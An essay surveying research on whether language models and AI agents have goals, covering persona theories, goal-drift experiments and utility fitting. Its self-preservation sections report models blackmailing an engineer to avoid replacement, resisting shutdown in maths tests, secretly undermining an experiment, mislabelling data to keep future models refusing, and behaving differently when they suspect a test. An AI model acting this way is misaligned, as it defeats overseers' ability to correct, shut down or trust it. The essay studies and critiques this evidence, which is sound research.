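Goals that belong only to a character can still do harm, because the character's actions are real if the model can send emails or use a bank account. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone whom an agent has tricked into sending money would take little comfort from learning that it was playing a role. A played goal can also satisfy the behavioural definition of wanting, because an agent that plays a persistent buyer well enough will keep trying until it has the ticket. However, the role-play view implies that such goals may be easy to displace, since a change in the conversation can change the role.

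The comparison with acting also suggests that someone with their own purposes is playing the character. Keeling and Street (2026) examine this in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, using a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to have a good game and her ideas about the queen. This explanation also applies when Roberta stops playing to argue about the rules. There is therefore no need to attribute desires to the queen as well as to Roberta.

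Keeling and Street argue that nothing with aims of its own lies behind a chatbot's character. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and a model outside a conversation doesn't behave like a person with aims. If they are right, the best psychological explanation of what the chatbot writes refers to the character's own desires. The character also isn't merely imagined by the user, as the personality of the castaway's volleyball is in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who make the same wrong prediction about a chatbot can both correct it when they see the reply, but two people predicting the volleyball's opinions would have no reason to agree. The argument relies on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street adopt without trying to prove, and on the claim that nothing behind the character has aims. Whether that claim is true depends on what training does to the model.

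### Training as a choice of character

Shanahan and his co-authors were writing about base models, which have learned only to predict text. They thought further training might blur the line between simulator and character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic have since proposed, in *The Persona Selection Model*, that a base model learns to simulate many kinds of character and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

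This would explain a result known as emergent misalignment. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to programming. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. When researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the wider change didn't occur, which fits this explanation because a helpful character would also write insecure code if asked.

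Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all the goal-directed behaviour in such a system, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model has no aims and is like an operating system on which characters run. At the other, it is an alien creature, which people in the field call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism, a router, that selects which character to present.

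One observation by Marks and colleagues counts against the shoggoth view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. An alien with its own agenda would presumably have pursued that agenda instead. But another test shows that the Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a script for poisoning a city's water, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

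A model that only simulated characters faithfully should not bias a user's coin flip towards the outcome the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues suggest three explanations for this bias. The model may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, it may have learned to write stories in which things go as the Assistant would wish, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything it writes. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under all three, changing the weights changed what the system favours even when the Assistant isn't speaking. This counts against Keeling and Street's claim that nothing behind the character has aims, but doesn't refute it, because leakage would not require a second agent.

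### One agent for each conversation

If a model doesn't have a stable set of desires, perhaps each of its conversations does. Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He doesn't think we are talking to the model itself, because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of quasi-desires. He also rejects theidea that we are talking to a particular piece of hardware, since one server may handle the opening message and another the reply, while each handles many other conversations at the same time.

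An online shopping basket is also a virtual entity. As *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* explains, Amazon's basket runs on machines around the world, but it persists and we can reliably put things in it, so nobody says it isn't real. Chalmers also compares chatbots with the television series *Severance*, in which employees can't remember their private lives while at work or their work while at home. On that comparison, Monday's booking agent and Tuesday's would be two agents with no memory of each other.

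Simon Goldstein also treats each conversation as having its own agent. He suspects that much talk of role-play comes from looking for a single set of desires for the whole model. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he and Harvey Lederman propose that each of these agents wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt sets as a goal. This explains Maya's ticket well, since both agents want to be helpful and differ only in what the manager asked for.

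The question of what exactly we are talking to has some consequences when a company switches models halfway through a conversation, although Congdon thinks it is interesting but leads to a dead end. Chalmers says the same agent continues, because the new model takes over the old one's context. He calls a sequence linked in this way a thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch creates a new agent. As a model processes each token, it stores numerical information that it uses to produce later tokens. A model with different weights can't use this information, so the new model has to process the transcript again and build its own.

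If the scaffold switched models while the agent was booking Maya's train, the instruction to buy a ticket would survive because it is in the transcript, but any plan the old model had formed and not written down might be lost. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch after the words "His hunger" in the couplet about the carrot. The old model had planned to end the line with "rabbit", but the new one would have only the words so far and might end it with "habit".

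They also think that a conversation may be too large a unit, since its character can change partway through. People sometimes write to Chalmers to say they have found a conscious being in a chatbot after long conversations with it, and he calls this type of character "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin gave a conversation of this kind to a model called Qwen 3 32B and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then kept the text the same but shifted the model's stored information about its own earlier replies by about 15% in a direction associated with the ordinary assistant. After that, it called itself a language model every time. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona can persist through a conversation partly in the model's internal activity, not only in the words.

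Preferences seem to change with the persona. Gilg, Beckmann, Butlin and a colleague studied a pattern of activity that indicates how much a model favours a task. The pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it became strong for phishing when the model took on an evil persona. A model can also play a role without changing so much. When asked to play Voldemort, the ordinary assistant still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character doesn't. We therefore can't tell whose goals these are from the character's name alone.

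Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one could reasonably identify the agent with the conversation, with the part of a conversation that has a single persona, or with the machinery in the model that produces that persona wherever it appears. The choice is partly about how to count agents. If a long argument with the manager made the booking assistant resentful, we could say that one agent had changed or that a second had replaced it. Either way, we would expect the same bookings, and to predict them we would need to know which persona was active.

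### Where to draw the boundary

So far the candidates have all been the model or something that it produces. But a model without any goal can be part of a larger system that has one. A calculator has no interest in where an aeroplane goes, yet an autopilot that relies on its sums will hold a course through crosswinds. Greenblatt made a similar point about companies and their employees. Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

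1. A model answers questions of the form "What should I do next to bring about X?" equally well for any X. Someone who looked only at its inputs and outputs would find no outcome that it consistently favoured.
2. A scaffold asks it the question repeatedly with the same X, carries out each answer and reports what went wrong.
3. The model and scaffold together bring about X from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
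4. So the combined system wants X in the behavioural sense, although the model doesn't.

This seems right, so showing that a model has no goals wouldn't show that an agent built on it has none. The agent's goal can also become firmer without any change to the model. People who want an agent to do harder tasks have a reason to let it handle more obstacles by itself, and they can do this by improving the scaffold, as Oota and colleagues did when they gave each subgoal to a separate worker.

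We can draw the boundary of the system wherever we like. If we include the manager, the system wants Maya at the meeting, and if we include the whole firm, it wants the income from the contract. But each boundary leads to a different prediction. If the manager goes on holiday and the agent keeps looking for a ticket, the manager wasn't a necessary part of what was pursuing the ticket. If the search stops as soon as someone turns off the loop that repeats the question, the loop was necessary. It makes sense to attribute the goal to the smallest system that would go on pursuing it when everything outside that system changed.

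A model could also behave as if it had a goal that none of its characters has, as an example from Marks and colleagues shows. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know the results. The system as a whole reliably hides what it knows, but neither character wants to hide anything, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the concealment.

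### How long does an assigned goal last?

If an agent's goal belongs entirely to its prompt, the goal should last as long as the prompt does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with agents that ran a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the context, instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch. The researchers compared the share of its budget that went into stocks serving its assigned goal with and without this pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the agent's drift score was 0.2.

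All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents meant to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those meant to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Training may have given the models some preference for low emissions, or the emails favouring low emissions may have been more persuasive. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

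Arike and colleagues also tested whether an instrumental goal could replace the final one. They told some agents to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and then to use it to reduce emissions. The longer the agents spent making money, the more they drifted from the final goal afterwards. Drift also rose with the agents' tendency to continue patterns in the context, so they may have simply carried on with what they had been doing rather than come to value money for its own sake.

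Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with a slightly different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*

*A* is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and *T* is the total. A score of 0 means all the money is in the right stocks, and 1 means it is all in the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure, but the seven newer models and variants tested, all from 2025, stayed at 0 apart from minor fluctuations.

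This stability was fragile. The researchers had other models continue a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, adopted its drift and mostly made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually seemed to recognise the right goal but often failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

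In Chalmers's terms, each of these runs was a single thread in which the model changed. For Qwen and Gemini, the drift passed from one model to the next through the transcript, which fits the idea that the thread has the goal. But the GPT-5 models received the same transcript and didn't drift, so the goal also depends on the weights, which determine how much an agent relies on its instructions and how much on the record of what it has done. However, all the takeovers continued a single run. Another agent's transcript had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency department, where Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first, so they regard the results there as preliminary.

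The prompt can also contain more than one goal. In another test, a user's message contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini mostly didn't. Qwen followed the system prompt third most often, yet it drifted elsewhere, so favouring the system prompt doesn't reliably prevent drift.

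In the experiment closest to the case of Maya's ticket, researchers had each model maximise profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt it. They may have failed to detect the change, or given more weight to their record of seeking profits. The equivalent for the booking agent would be to change "buy" to "cancel" in Monday's instruction and leave the record of its attempts to buy the ticket in the context. Some models would cancel the order, and others might well keep trying to buy the ticket.

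## What do tests of self-preserving behaviour show about what models want?

Suppose tickets for the 7.40 don't go on sale until two, and the manager tells the booking agent that the firm will shut it down at noon. If the agent tries to delay the shutdown, it may want to keep running, or it may only want to buy the ticket, which it can't do after it is shut down. It may think the message is part of a test, or be writing what a computer in a film would do if threatened. Since 2025 researchers have put models in situations like this, and people often cite the results as evidence that models want to survive.

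### An assistant facing replacement

Anthropic ran the most famous of these tests in 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. When the emails also described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reported this figure from the system card, the safety assessment that Anthropic publishes with a model.

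Anthropic's researchers then tested models from several developers in similar scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and other companies' models also did harmful things. The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether the goal in its instructions conflicted with the company's new plans. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour. When they removed both from the blackmail scenario, the blackmail stopped.

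That control shows that the models were responding to the threat or the conflict, and not simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they came across. The version with only a threat of replacement comes closest to evidence of self-preservation, because the model had no assigned goal that its removal would defeat. But the scenario can't show much about wanting in the behavioural sense, because the model had very few ways to keep running. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researchers, by their own account, had closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The 96% rate therefore measures how often Opus 4 took the route left open to it, and doesn't show whether it would have looked for another.

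The researchers may not have been aiming for more than that. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. This seems to count against the idea that they were only playing along with a test. However, the researchers didn't control which runs a model would take to be real, so whatever led it to that conclusion may also have affected what it did next.

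The pattern may not hold for newer models either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes secretly undermined an experiment it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.

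### A part in a story

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the technical report on this work, concludes that accidentally rewarding such behaviour in training was not the main cause. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. According to the report, when the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would, probably because it had learned from science fiction how AIs behave.

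To test this, the researchers changed the AI's name in a related scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude. The scenario was about sabotage rather than survival, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that the model was protecting itself, since we would then expect it to do less for an AI with another name.

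The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger set that also included documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This fits the persona account from the previous section, though the stories could also have changed the model's own preferences. Either way, the behaviour did not come from a drive that any capable system must have.

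### What newer models do

The 2025 rates no longer describe Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. But a perfect score is weak evidence of what a model wants, because developers can get one by training on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that this training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but that the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained this way. Later models' scores may also reflect descriptions of the test in their training data.

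Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored during internal use. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and was not pursuing "any independent goal". This judgment also attributes a goal to the model, and checking it would require seeing whether the workarounds stopped when they no longer helped with the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

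Good results are harder to interpret if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and that this had affected one of its choices. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 avoids interfering with its supervisors partly because it has noticed the test, we can't assume that it would do the same outside one.

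### Shutting down in the middle of a maths test

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results of a simpler experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, it told the model that the next request would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

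When Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade said that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to reconcile conflicting orders. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* they rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions:

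| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow this | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, so keep making requests | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have submitted your answers | 100% |

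The researchers counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

In the last version, they returned to the original instructions and moved the shutdown to the end of the task. This is a counterfactual test like the one with the key and the door. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish the maths should stop avoiding it once the maths is done, while a model that wants to keep running for its own sake would still have a reason to resist. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. If the runs are independent, Gemini's true rate of resistance in this version is unlikely to be above about 0.3%.

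So the two attributions make different predictions, and the results favour the one that says Gemini wanted to finish the task. In the behavioural sense, Gemini's continued operation was at most an instrumental goal, which the model dropped when staying on no longer helped with the maths. The experiment gives no direct evidence about the functional sense, because the researchers read the model's written reasoning but didn't examine its internal activity.

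The version in which Gemini is told that it will be wiped is less informative than it looks. The researchers added the threat to instructions that had already produced perfect compliance, so a mild preference for survival could have had no effect. They accept that their results don't rule one out. It would have been better to add the threat to the version with 84% compliance and see whether the figure fell.

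The clarified instructions also did more than say that the shutdown came first. They told Gemini to keep making requests, because it had sometimes tried to comply by stopping altogether. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. DeepMind also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown the most, which weakens Thorstad's use of the results as a reason to doubt that models resist shutdown when they understand the request.

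It is also unclear what a model that wanted to survive would be trying to save. Shutting down the machine in the maths test leaves the weights untouched and only ends a session, and most sessions end soon anyway. Wiping the model deletes the weights. If each conversation has its own agent, as Goldstein suggests, that agent might care about the session ending but not about what happened to the weights.

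### Was Palisade wrong?

A Palisade researcher replied that the organisation had never claimed to have found a survival drive. Like Google DeepMind, Palisade thinks the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete tasks. But the researcher also said that Palisade's wording about priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts, they worked less well than its own.

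The reply also argued more generally that there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find one that stops a particular behaviour, and that finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred. By the same reasoning, it also matters how long researchers searched for a prompt that produced the behaviour. Palisade says it saw resistance on about the second thing it tried, which suggests that the behaviour wasn't rare in that kind of situation.

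People commenting on the DeepMind post disagreed about whether the original orders were ambiguous. One asked whether a student who had been told to let someone take his pen during a quiz would try to hide it. A reply on behalf of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, a player may well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game. Gemini's reasoning gives this some support. In 89% of the runs in which it had advance notice and still didn't comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. However, a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour.

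The longer argument was about whether the explanation should reassure anyone. One commenter said the instrumental convergence argument predicts exactly this reasoning, in which a system works out that it can't finish a task if someone turns it off. On this view, the system doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can reach the same conclusion again in every session, whatever its task. The reply, much like Christiano's to Soares, was that people who can set a system's goal in each session can also tell it that allowing shutdown comes first.

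Both points seem right, but the second depends on the instruction working, as it did for Gemini and almost did for Grok 4. It also depends on people foreseeing which instructions they will need. The commenter doubted that a general reminder to respect the user's intentions would have been enough. The DeepMind side agreed, because the model didn't know what the user intended.

### Chimpanzees and loaded words

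Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think much of this research repeats the mistakes of an earlier project. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been making up a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Her teachers recorded impressive moments like this without working out how often they would happen by chance.

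The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, but the recordings showed that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, sixteen signs long. Nim could have just learned to keep signing until the orange arrived. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

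Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdote in research on AI. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it had poor eyesight. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself.

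They also think that researchers often lack proper controls and let the cover story shape how they interpret the results. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, which sounds like resistance. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver in the same way without alarming anybody. Words such as "willing" and "pretending" then imply that the model has a mind. When an actor plays a gangster convincingly, we don't conclude that he wants to hurt people offstage.

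The dessert comparison is useful because it separates how frightening a result is from what it shows about wanting, but it doesn't fit every case. "Wavering" is a poor description of models that avoided shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. Developers also train models to refuse to cause serious harm, so blackmailing someone goes against a model's training in a way that recommending the wrong dessert does not.

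The criticism about controls applies to some studies more than others. Anthropic removed both pressures in its blackmail scenario, and Palisade and Google DeepMind varied their instructions. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise an earlier Anthropic study for comparing two nearly identical conditions.

They also consider the objection that someone worried about the worst case may feel a single alarming example is enough. They answer that one example can show that a behaviour is possible, but that we need to know whether it recurs, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. They concede that models, unlike apes, are becoming more capable every few months, so researchers may sometimes have good reason to publish early.

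In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that we learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of AI developing a will to survive. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the CAPTCHA story on two television programmes and in a newspaper, and Gefter calls his version "wildly misleading".

This is a fair explanation of why the CAPTCHA story spread in the form it did. It explains Palisade's results less well, because the number of runs in which Grok 4 avoided shutdown doesn't depend on how anyone tells the story. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, stories about AI also helped cause the behaviour, because developers trained models on people's stories about machines that fight for survival, and some of the models then behaved like those machines.

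### What a convincing test would vary

Lynch and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They gave models transcripts in which another model refused an order, such as one to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens, and asked whether that model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the researchers varied what they said the labels would be used for. When told that "non-compliant" labels would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate was 27.8% when no consequence was stated and 16.7% when the consequence was attached to "compliant" labels instead.

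The transcripts were the same, so the difference must come from what the model read about the consequences. The labels were therefore partly organised around the outcome that future models go on refusing. This resembles preserving one's goals more than preserving one's existence, and it may not be about the model itself at all. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 objected to training "future versions of me", but in others it objected only to discouraging an AI from refusing harmful requests. The researchers had told each model that the labels were for its own developer's training. Telling Claude that they were for another company's models would help separate the two motives.

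The effect also depends on the situation. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of them. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, largely because it usually declined to give either label.

One could test for a wish to survive in the same way, by changing one feature of the threat at a time. For the booking agent, three changes would separate the explanations fairly well:

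| Change | If it wants the ticket | If it wants to keep running | If it is playing a threatened AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague will buy the ticket after the shutdown | Accepts the shutdown | Resists | Probably resists |
| The agent will keep running but lose access to the booking site | Resists | Accepts the change | Probably accepts the change |
| The shutdown appears in a dull maintenance notice | Resists | Resists | Probably accepts the shutdown |

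The instructions about obeying should stay the same in every version of the test, and they should be weak enough that the agent resists only some of the time. Otherwise the agent may comply 100% of the time in every version, as Gemini did when DeepMind threatened to wipe it.

Varying what is under threat would also help. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to protect other models (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation could account for some of the behaviour that people have taken for self-preservation, without requiring a model to care about its own survival. If an agent defends a customer database from deletion as vigorously as it defends itself or another model, it may just be protecting whatever its work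 depends on.

To support a claim about wanting in the behavioural sense, researchers would have to block the agent's usual way of avoiding shutdown and see whether it found others, in settings that don't resemble the published tests. For a functional claim, they would have to find a state inside the network that drives the resistance. If suppressing that state made the agent accept shutdown but still work just as hard to get Maya's ticket, there would be some reason to say that it had wanted to keep running as well as to get the ticket.

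## Does saying what a system wants help to predict it?

On Monday evening two people read the log of how the booking agent got Maya's ticket. One says that the agent wanted to get her to the meeting. The other says that it followed the usual steps of an online purchase, which it had learned from thousands of similar ones. Both can explain every line, so they can't tell from the log which of them understands the agent better. But suppose a rail strike on Wednesday means Maya has to get to Leeds some other way. If both people write down beforehand what they expect the agent to do, their predictions may well differ, and at least one of them will be wrong.

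### What a fair test requires

The strike allows a fair test because it differs from anything in the log and because both people commit themselves before they see the result. The person who attributes a goal expects the agent to look for a coach, and then for a lift if the coaches are full. That forecast needs serious rivals:

- **Training data:** the agent will do whatever people in the text it learned from most often do when trains stop running.
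- **Habit:** it will try to buy a rail ticket anyway, because that is its usual next step.
- **Imitation:** it will do what a conscientious assistant in a story would do, perhaps apologise and wait for instructions.
- **Error:** it will make mistakes that don't lean towards any particular outcome.

Suppose one forecaster thinks an agent has a particular goal and another thinks it acts from habit. In each of ten unfamiliar situations, the first assigns a probability of 0.8 to what the agent then does, and the second assigns it 0.4. The ten actions together are then 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times as probable if the agent has the goal as if it acts from habit.

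An explanation of what an agent wanted deserves much less credit if people think of it only after the agent has acted. If the agent books a coach, someone can say that it wanted to get Maya to Leeds, but if it stops and asks the manager, the same person can say that it wanted to please the manager. A person who was ready to give either explanation had not predicted what the agent would do, however convincing the chosen explanation sounds. Some goal fits any behaviour, so people can always find an explanation of this kind.

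Explaining the agent's behaviour by its training can be compatible with explaining it by a goal, because training may be why the agent tries to get Maya to attend. The two explanations compete only when they lead to different predictions.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A model's preferences can help predict its behaviour only if they are reasonably consistent from one question to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how consistent preferences are in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", showed each model two at a time, and made it choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

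They then fitted a utility function to these choices. Their method assumes that the value a model places on an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, around an average μ and with a variance σ². The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²) )

where Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Suppose that three outcomes have averages of 1, 0 and −1, and that each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should choose the first over the third 98% of the time, which is a forecast about a pair that nobody need have asked about.

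Such forecasts became more accurate as models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled. The researchers could also use simple probes to read the utilities fairly well from the larger models' internal activity.

One of their experiments concerned instrumental goals. They described 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. A model that values a situation for what it leads to should rate a situation with a 70% chance of the good ending above one with a 20% chance. Ratings fitted this pattern better as models got larger, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The ratings therefore seem to depend on what each situation is likely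 to lead to.

This is only partly a fair test. The researchers could check the fitted utilities against choices they hadn't used for the fit, but those choices were further questions in the same format. They came closer to a new situation when they asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, though the model still only had to say what it would save. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the forecast was still wrong in more than a third of cases.

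### When the wording changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the answer format while keeping the questions the same. The options ran either from "very important" down to "not at all important" or in the reverse order, and the model had to reply either with a number or with the words.

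Changes such as reordering the options should not affect the answers of someone with a settled opinion, but every model's answers changed significantly. The average shift was often larger than the typical difference between the countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who used the answers to judge which country a model resembled might therefore have been measuring the effect of the order of the options.

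They also examined whether a model's views on some issues predict its views on others. When they grouped models and countries by only a few cultural dimensions, the results were almost random, and the groups depended heavily on which dimensions they had picked. They report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. If a model picks one outcome 55% of the time, the fitting procedure will rank that outcome higher, even though the model might have answered "no preference" every time if that option had been available. The most quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, comes from many forced choices of this kind. It would therefore be rash to use that result to predict how an agent built on GPT-4o would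 allocate ambulances.

The two sets of results can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent, and the tendency they found is what remained after averaging. Khan and colleagues measured how far a single answer can differ from any such tendency. An average tendency is much more useful for predicting a thousand answers taken together than for predicting the next one, which is usually what people want to know when they ask what an agent will do with Maya's ticket. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

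### From stated preferences to choices with consequences

Economists often distrust what people say they want and look instead at what they choose. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues applied this approach to language models that anyone can download in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026; first published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in 2025). In their main exercise, a model divided a sum of money between itself and another party who had no say. A player who cared only about money would keep everything, but most of the models offered close to half.

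The researchers described these choices with a standard formula for people who dislike inequality. For someone who has more than the other party, it amounts to

utility = own share − β × (own share − other's share)

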